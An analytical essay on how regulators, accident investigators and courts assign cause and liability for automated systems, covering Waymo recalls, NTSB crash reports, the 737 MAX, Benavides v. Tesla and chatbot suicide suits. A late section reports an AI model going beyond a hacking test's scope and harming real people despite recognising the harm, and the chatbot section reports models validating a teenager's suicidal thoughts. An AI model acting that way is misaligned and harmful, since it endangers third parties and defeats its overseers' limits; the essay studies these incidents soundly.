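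This is a bad sign for the remedy, but it doesn't prove that the remedy failed. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, compared with almost a year between the update and the query. If there had been 12 incidents in those eight weeks and 18 in the 36 school weeks afterwards, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from 1.5 a week to 0.5. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per car could have fallen further. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate the actual rates, because the agency marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

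A lower rate might not be enough, because a remedy that removes the cause of a behaviour should prevent any further incidents from that cause. The later passings could mean that the correction was incomplete, that new software brought the behaviour back, or that the cars were passing buses for some other reason.

At least one passing involved a remote human operator. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped behind a school bus, received assistance from an operator in Michigan and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. If the operator told the car to go, better predictions would not have prevented the passing. Waymo would have to change its instructions to staff or stop the car from accepting such advice while the arm is out, and NHTSA would have to decide whether the operator's mistake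 is part of the vehicle's defect. Waymo seems to accept that its cars rely partly on remote staff to drive safely, since its construction remedy included more remote assistance.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording and reporting the incident, and Waymo's first known case didn't lead to one.

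A better measure would be the number of times Waymo's cars passed a stopped bus illegally, divided by the number of stopped buses they met. If the cars pass with probability q at each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of no passings in n encounters is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the faulty software passed one bus in 500, and Waymo wants to show that the new rate is below one in 5,000. If the new rate were exactly one in 5,000, the chance of seeing no passings in 15,000 encounters would be about 5 per cent, so Waymo would need about that many encounters in a row without a passing to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. A large fleet could collect that many during a school year, but a few weeks without a passing would show very little. Simulation is faster, and Waymo can replay every known incident with the new software. Software that handles all the replays correctly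 may still have learned only to handle buses like the ones in the recordings, so the tests also need to include situations that the developers didn't use when making the fix.

### Closed lanes again, and California's ban

The construction-zone problem also returned. Waymo had listed 13 entries into construction zones between 11 April and 18 May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after the June remedy, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

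That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The counts alone don't prove that the June remedy had no effect, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by the autumn. The three entries on 9 November are stronger evidence against the November update, because they came soon after it and involved the situation it was meant to prevent.

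On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall (26E086) covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The June recall concerned construction zones, and the new one concerns closed lanes and includes the sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth, so Waymo could argue that this is a different defect. But construction is a common reason for closing a lane, and the cars drove past cones in both May and November. If each set of incidents counts as a new defect, a company can report that it has remedied every one while its cars keep making much the same mistake. NHTSA could avoid this by asking how often the cars enter any lane they should stay out of, whatever the cause.

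The company's other recall that day concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of them. A human driver would normally remember the signal and keep waiting. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

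California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways in mid-November without waiting for another remedy. It called the company's driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway lanes* (2026) reports that the department also cited a car that had tried to get past a police cruiser slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recall.

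Waymo called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety, and said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents. It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. That may be true of the service as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the cars have stopped entering closed lanes. Waymo would have to report how many closures its cars encountered after an update and how many they entered. It can't collect that evidence on freeways while its cars stay off them.

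## How accident investigators state the cause when nothing broke

NHTSA has to decide whether a robotaxi's driving amounts to a safety defect, whereas the NTSB only has to explain why an accident happened. The NTSB can name a design, a company or a state agency as part of the cause without deciding that any of them failed to meet a legal standard. Its reports on automated cars therefore give a fuller account than a recall form of how a death happened when no part had broken, although much depends on the board's wording.

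### Findings, probable cause and recommendations

A full NTSB report ends with findings, a probable cause and recommendations. The findings are numbered conclusions, and the first usually rules out possible causes. The probable cause is a single paragraph that states what caused the accident and then lists contributing factors. In the recommendations, the NTSB asks particular organisations to make specific changes.

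The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida. In the first of its 13 findings, the board found no evidence that either driver was tired or that any mechanical system had failed. In the third, it wrote that the Tesla's automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing its path. The board also investigated why the driver hadn't braked.

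The board put this down partly to Autopilot's design. The driver had used the automation for 37 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The board concluded that sensing a hand on the wheel was a poor way to measure attention. It also objected that drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads Tesla hadn't intended it for. The manual warned against this, but one board member, Christopher Hart, pointed out in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual.

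The same report notes that NHTSA had found no defect in the system. The two conclusions are compatible because NHTSA was looking for an unreasonable risk, and a design can contribute to an accident even if it is reasonable and every competitor uses it. The board could make recommendations without showing that anyone had broken the law. It asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for, and it asked NHTSA to find a way to check that the carmakers had done so.

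### "Overreliance", "system limitations" and "safety culture"

Two more people died in crashes involving automation in March 2018. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber was developing killed a pedestrian. Five days later, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the paved wedge between a highway and its exit lane and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing its driver. The board's accounts are the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The board worded the three causes quite differently:

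| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors that concern the automation or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The truck driver failed to give way, and the Tesla's driver was inattentive "due to overreliance on vehicle automation" | Autopilot's design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and use that went against Tesla's warnings |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered the car off its course "due to system limitations", and the driver, probably distracted by a phone game, relied on it too much | The car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" |
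| Tempe, 2018 | The operator was looking at her phone and failed to monitor the road and the driving system | Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency, all resulting from its "inadequate safety culture" |

Only the Mountain View statement includes the automation's behaviour in the probable cause. This may be because Autopilot steered the car towards the barrier, whereas in Williston it just carried on. But "system limitations" is vague. It resembles "functional insufficiency", the term used in the vehicle standards, but an engineer can't learn from it whether to change the training data, the cameras or the roads where drivers can use the system.

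The Tempe statement mentions the driving system only as something the operator failed to monitor. The board dealt with the system's mistakes in its findings, where it criticised Uber for managing the software's limitations badly. It reasoned that a system still under development will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. The statement might well have been different if a car on sale to the public had made the same mistakes.

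### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and none of them reported a failure. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never recognised her as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators reconstructed what happened from the car's records:

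| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
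| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The repeated "nowhere" came from a rule about memory. To calculate how fast something is moving, a system needs at least two positions:

velocity = (new position − old position) ÷ time between them

Suppose a woman is 4 metres from the car's lane and has walked 1.4 metres towards it in the past second. At that speed, she will reach it in about three seconds. Her current position alone doesn't show whether she is moving. Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so each time it reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new, stationary object.

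A second rule assigned likely goals by object type. The system predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and it assigned no goal to unknown objects. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have used a pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The system planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to take over. It didn't alert the operator when this pause began. After the pause, it would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the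 system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

The one-second pause probably mattered less than it seems. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second that passed. If the car had started braking at once, the speed it could have lost in the remaining 1.2 seconds was roughly

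½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 miles per hour

After the crash, Uber raised this limit to 20. With the new limit and the same cap on braking force, the car could have slowed by about 16 miles per hour. But the best chance of saving her came earlier, while the system was still predicting that she would stay out of the car's path.

### What was learned and what was programmed

A trained network presumably produced the classifications, since the board describes the development of such systems as relying on machine learning, and sorting objects into types is a typical use of it. People at Uber chose the rules about memory, goals and braking, and could have read, debated and changed them before anyone died.

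A network that switches between "vehicle" and "bicycle" needn't be dangerous. If the system had kept the object's earlier positions, it might have predicted a collision even without a stable classification. Because the memory rule discarded those positions, a common weakness of learned classifiers led the system to miss that someone was crossing the road.

Uber could also have anticipated the situation. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained operators with motorised dummies that crossed the same way.

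Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

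After the crash, Uber made the system keep earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the pause and let the car brake even when that would only soften an impact. It also made Volvo's braking work alongside its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But that software also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new rules would have helped with the old network.

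The most direct cause was still the operator's inattention. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. But the board also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

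### Leveson's argument about interactions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties. A system can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that each meet their requirements.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that unfolding the landing legs produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it could. Following its requirements, the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had made sure that their requirements were safe together.

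Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators who use her accident model, STAMP, ask what limits a system had to stay within, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why that didn't work. These controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. Each acts on its own information and assumptions about the situation, and accidents often happen when these are wrong. In Tempe, the software classified the pedestrian as a stationary object in another lane. Uber's engineers assumed the operator would be watching the road, and she seems to have assumed that the car could manage without her.

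The classifier complicates this account because it never identified a pedestrian, which is a failure in the ordinary sense. But requirements for learned components are usually statistical, so a network can miss a pedestrian and still meet them. Leveson's argument applies especially well to such components, because their designers know the components will sometimes be wrong and have to rely on the rest of the system to handle the errors.

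### The Boeing 737 MAX

This can also happen without machine learning, as two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both airliners had a conventionally programmed function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both crashes the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS responded to it as designed, repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

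On the first aircraft, operated by Lion Air, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor by about 21 degrees. An investigator would have found the error by comparing the sensor with a sound one. But sensors fail from time to time, and an airliner should survive the loss of one. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it.

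Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the sensor's calibration, the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the manuals' lack of information about MCAS. Replacing the sensor would have dealt with only one of them. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time the angle became too steep. Its engineers could work out what to change by reading MCAS's rules, but they couldn't do the same by reading a network's weights.

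### If everyone is a cause, who has to fix it?

Critics object that accounts like these spread the cause so widely that nobody has to act. In the Tempe crash, the board named the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona's transport department, and each could blame the others. When the report came out, some 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its rules for test cars with an operator inside. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

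The board's experience with Tesla also supports the objection. In March 2019, a year and a half after the Williston report, another Tesla using partial automation drove under a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB gave almost the same probable cause as before, but added as a contributing factor Tesla's "failure to limit the use of the system" to the conditions it was designed for. The board had recommended that limit in 2017.

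Defenders of the approach can reply that naming more causes doesn't make any one of them less of a cause. If an accident needed five conditions, anyone who controlled one of them could have prevented it by removing that condition. An investigation that blamed only the Tempe operator might have ended with her dismissal, leaving the next operator alone at night in the same car with the same software. A longer list of causes also gives investigators more changes to recommend, and the board addresses each recommendation to a named organisation.

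The reply is convincing, but naming several causes doesn't guarantee that anyone will make the changes. Boeing had to fix MCAS because regulators around the world had grounded the 737 MAX, whereas nobody made Tesla follow the Williston recommendation. The difference was enforcement, and the board would have had no more power over Tesla if it had named a single cause. Vague wording is a bigger weakness than a long list of causes, because a phrase such as "system limitations", unlike "failure to limit the use of the system", doesn't identify who should act.

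### A wrong answer about a school bus

The board may soon have to make a similar choice about a car with no driver. Its inquiry HWY26FH007 concerns a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the company's school-bus recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, does not give a probable cause.

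The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty car, coming towards it, was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

The simplest explanation is that the agent made a mistake. If the board follows its approach in Tempe, it could name that mistake as the probable cause and Waymo's training or procedures as contributing factors. An investigator using Leveson's approach would also ask why the car needed help, what the agent could see, and why one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. The car was behaving correctly until the agent answered, so a feature meant to make it safer made it less safe. Even if Waymo retrained the agent, a wrong answer could still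 set the car moving.

### Explaining a language model's conduct

Investigators of language models have begun to write causal accounts too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally available models were off.

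AISI first attributed the behaviour largely to its own test. According to Cyber Daily, it said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The NTSB found the same kind of cause at Uber, where the people running a test also relied on a safeguard that didn't work.

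In October, AISI (2026) added "failures of model alignment" as a contributing cause. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. An alignment failure is therefore a departure from what people wanted the model to do, much like a failure in the engineers' vocabulary. The phrase doesn't explain how the behaviour arose, so it is somewhat vague, like "system limitations".

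For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often went ahead in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so a lack of information can't explain all of its conduct. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

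None of this identifies what in training was responsible. In an assessment of separate security incidents, Anthropic looked for the origin of similar biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and "could not identify a single root cause". It found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time and suggested that newer training environments might be why.

AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so both had a stake in what they were investigating, whereas the NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates. But AISI could put the same system back in much the same situation and change one detail at a time, which crash investigators can rarely do. AISI also wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected, a lesson close to the one the NTSB drew in Tempe.

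## Design-defect claims over trained behaviour in US courts

The NTSB can name several causes of a crash without deciding who is liable, but a court has to decide whether the carmaker must pay. Suppose a car fails to brake for a hay wagon and injures the farmer on the tractor pulling it, and the farmer sues the carmaker. Product liability is mostly state law, so what the farmer has to prove depends partly on where the crash happened. In every state, the farmer must prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the injury.

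### Three ways to prove that the car was defective

In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) in the Tesla case *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended use or another foreseeable use. The farmer would argue that anyone who buys a car with automatic braking expects it to brake for a large trailer in broad daylight. The farmer wouldn't have to explain the network or propose a better one.

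The maker could reply that ordinary people have no firm expectations of how such complicated technology handles unusual situations. A similar argument worked in California, after a two-year-old climbed into a parked Tesla and drove it into his mother, Mallory Harcourt. She relied only on the consumer-expectations test, having given up the alternative test before trial. Axelrad (2026), in *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation*, reports that the Court of Appeal held that that test didn't apply, which ended her case. A hay wagon on a country road is much less unusual than a toddler at the wheel, but the farmer would be wise to use both tests if the state allows it.

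The alternative is the risk-utility test. It asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In its simplest form, the comparison is

net benefit = harm avoided − cost of the change − new harm

Suppose the maker's 50,000 cars hit 50 hay wagons a year, and each crash causes an average of $100,000 in injuries and damage. Retraining with more pictures of wagons would prevent 45 of these crashes and cost $500,000 a year. This would avoid $4.5 million in harm a year, for a net benefit of $4 million if the change does no new harm.

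The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it. Under the *Restatement*, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes must not be solely responsible. Raji and colleagues expected this doctrine to help people injured by AI, because courts were increasingly using it when a product failed to do what it was plainly meant to do. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, went further in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), proposing that makers be held liable without proof of fault when nobody can explain why a driverless car crashed.

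The farmer would still have to address other explanations, such as mud on the camera or a driver pressing the accelerator. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) reports that a driver who blamed her crash on a Tesla touchscreen lost partly because she didn't have enough evidence to exclude causes unrelated to a defect. She also had no expert and no evidence that a safer design was feasible.

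The doctrine works best when the cause of the failure is unknown. If the farmer's expert finds that the training data had only ten pictures of hay wagons, the cause is mostly known, and the dispute becomes whether ten was a reasonable number. The inference is also weaker for a product that sometimes errs even when it is well designed. A steering wheel ordinarily comes off only if something is wrong with it, but a missed object may not indicate a defect, because every vision network misses some.

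### What could the better design have been?

The farmer could propose at least four kinds of alternative:

| Alternative design | What the farmer would need to show | The maker's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of hay wagons in training | A network trained on them brakes for wagons | It drives worse in other situations |
| An objective that penalises missed vehicles more heavily | It misses fewer wagons | It brakes more often for nothing |
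| An added safeguard, such as radar | The safeguard would have prevented this crash | Few competitors had it |
| A narrower permitted use, such as no automated driving on farm roads | The maker could have enforced the limit | Drivers on those roads would lose a useful feature |

The first two are hard to prove because the farmer's expert would need the maker's data and a lot of computing power to train another network. Researchers trained alternatives to the health score that predicted cost, but they had a hospital's records and a much simpler model. For a safeguard or a limit on use, the farmer may be able to point to a competitor's car that already has one.

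Retraining can also change how the network behaves in situations that don't involve wagons. Suppose the fleet drives 500 million miles a year and the retrained network brakes needlessly one extra time per 100,000 miles, or 5,000 extra times a year. If one in 50 of these incidents leads to a rear-end collision costing $30,000, the new harm is $3 million a year and the net benefit falls from $4 million to $1 million. If the increase in needless braking is twice as large, the new harm is $6 million and the alternative is worse than the original. The farmer's expert would therefore have to test how the new network drives in general, which takes far more work than showing that it stops for a wagon.

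A second network, trained the same way from different random starting weights, might be a more convincing alternative. If it had the same test score but braked for the wagon, a better design was clearly feasible. The maker would answer that it had no reason to prefer that network, since both scored the same on its tests. The farmer would reply that including a few wagons in the tests would have revealed the difference.

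Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whose work Raji and colleagues discuss, doubts that courts can settle how much testing is enough, since no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software has no bugs. He suggests borrowing from the law on crashworthiness, where courts accept that car crashes are inevitable and ask how much the car's design added to the harm. In the farmer's case, a court would then ask whether the carmaker had limited the damage that could result from failing to detect a wagon, for example with a second type of sensor or a lower top speed. Raji and colleagues reply that many AI products fail at such basic tasks that a court should have no trouble calling them defective. Recognising a hay wagon falls somewhere between a basic task and a rare exception, so their reply doesn't settle the farmer's case.

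### Manufacturing defect or design defect?

The farmer would prefer to call the error a manufacturing defect, because the maker would then be liable however careful it had been, and the farmer wouldn't have to prove that an alternative design was available.

The main argument for calling it a design defect is that every car has the same weights. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that because one operating system drives a whole fleet, courts should judge its design by how the fleet performs. To win on this basis, the farmer would have to show that the shared network was unreasonably dangerous, usually by comparing it with a better alternative.

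On the other side, the maker intended the car to brake for vehicles, and it didn't. One could also treat training as a production process, with the data, labels and objective as the design and the weights as the product. All the cars share the error, but that doesn't rule this out. If a furnace runs too cold for a year, every wheel made that year is weak, and each still departs from its design drawing. To win this way, the farmer would have to show what the maker intended and where the network departed from it.

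The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a version of this argument. They conceded that they had no evidence that any component differed from its intended design, but asked the judge to leave the question open because mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom called the argument "specious" and held that a manufacturing defect exists only when "something goes wrong in the manufacturing process" for the particular product, not when the defect runs throughout a product line. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and she had no evidence of a faulty training run.

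The network trained on scrambled labels would be a better test, because it departed from a plan that the maker had presumably written down. That is close to the furnace that ran too cold, although a judge who took Bloom's view of product lines might still reject it. The network trained on only ten pictures of wagons matched its plan, so any fault it has is in the design.

A chatbot's chance of giving a dangerous answer is a property of its design, even though its output is partly random. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to one user in 10,000 who ask the same question. All 10,000 users had the same chatbot with the same chance of a dangerous answer. The randomness seems to strengthen the manufacturing argument because the rare answer resembles a rare factory fault, but a kettle that leaves the factory without a screw differs from the others before anyone uses it.

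*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) focuses less on these categories. It suggests that courts use an AI system's observable characteristics to trace responsibility to the people who built and used it. For example, courts would treat the system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. That would help the farmer show that the maker had skimped on safeguards, but someone would still have to decide how many were enough.

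### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator to raise the speed to 62 miles per hour. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

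Benavides's family and Angulo based their case against Tesla mostly on safeguards. They argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that sensing hands on the steering wheel was a poor way to check that drivers were watching the road. McGee, the driver, had lost Autopilot 23 times in three months of ownership for ignoring its alerts. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could get it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

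Their third theory came closer to trained behaviour. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no warning and didn't brake. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, testified for the plaintiffs. Tesla objected that she couldn't specify how the system should have worked. Bloom allowed the testimony because, under the consumer-expectations test, an expert doesn't have to explain a product's internal workings to say reliably that it performed less safely than a reasonable consumer would have expected.

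Cummings also used a gap in the training labels to support the argument about roads. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, she cited a statement in the owner's manual that Tesla would label barriers for the vision system only on or near freeways and highways. She concluded that Autopilot was effectively blind to such obstacles elsewhere. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with her evidence that the car had detected so much at the junction. But her argument shows how a plaintiff can use a weakness in training to claim that the maker should have kept the car off roads it hadn't trained for, without having to build a better network.

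In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answered each theory. It wrote that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and that only the Cadillac CT6, which unlike Tesla's car was designed for hands-free driving, restricted it to certain roads. It also wrote that only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers. On the braking theory, Tesla said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and couldn't control the car. It added that every maker's emergency braking was then designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because reacting to objects outside that lane would cause more needless braking.

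If Tesla is right about shadow mode, the network recognised the Tahoe, but engineers had decided that the car shouldn't act on the network's output. The failure to brake would then result from an ordinary design choice rather than a learned error.

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he would have stopped if he had been looking. Bloom had ruled before the trial that an injury can have more than one legal cause. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, so a jury could find that its design had made him complacent.

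The plaintiffs also brought a claim about warnings. Tesla's manual contained pages of them, but McGee hadn't read it, which would normally defeat such a claim in Florida. Bloom let the claim go to the jury because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and the plaintiffs' expert said it was hard to find there. The car automatically displayed instructions for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but no warning that they could be killed if they didn't.

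In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Fintool reports that jurors put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee, who had settled separately. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver suing Tesla over his own injuries would get nothing in most states if fault were divided the same way. Tesla had won an earlier case, the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

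Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, asked the court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company the jury found less responsible than the driver doesn't deserve punishment. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument, plaintiffs will find it harder to propose a safeguard that only one competitor has used.

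In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on its throttle software, which casts doubt on a 2022 claim by Raji and colleagues that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict. *Benavides* is a clearer counterexample, since Autopilot is mainly software and the jury had to find it defective or its warnings inadequate. But the verdict doesn't establish that a network's learned error is a defect, because on Marquette Law School's reading the jurors accepted the theories about permitted roads and driver attention.

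### Are a chatbot's words a product?

Nobody disputes that a car is a product, but the makers of chatbots have argued that theirs are not. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on an app called Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it, its founders and Google. In California, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. The first two combine several kinds of complaint:

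| What the complaint targets | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that training at least partly produced | Sexual conversations, remarks about suicide, and characters that insisted they were real people | Answers that validated a suicidal teenager's thoughts and deepened his dependence on ChatGPT |
| Missing safeguards | No age check, no means of reporting problems, and no way to exclude indecent content | No automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and no parental controls |
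| Warnings | None to parents about the app's dangers | None about the risk of dependence |

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, and the companies argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a court had treated Lyft's app as a product because a crash victim blamed its design for distracting the driver.

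This distinction works well for the missing age check, which has nothing to do with what the characters said. It is harder to apply to trained behaviour, because a language model learns to produce words. A chatbot that has learned to encourage despair does so through sentences, so it is less plainly a product behaving badly than a car that has learned to ignore hay wagons. Conway avoided some of this difficulty by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A plaintiff who blamed the training alone might not be able to rely on that reasoning.

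The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the app's output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google responded that it hadn't created, designed or managed the app. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

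Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her ruling doesn't establish that the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide the question in that case.

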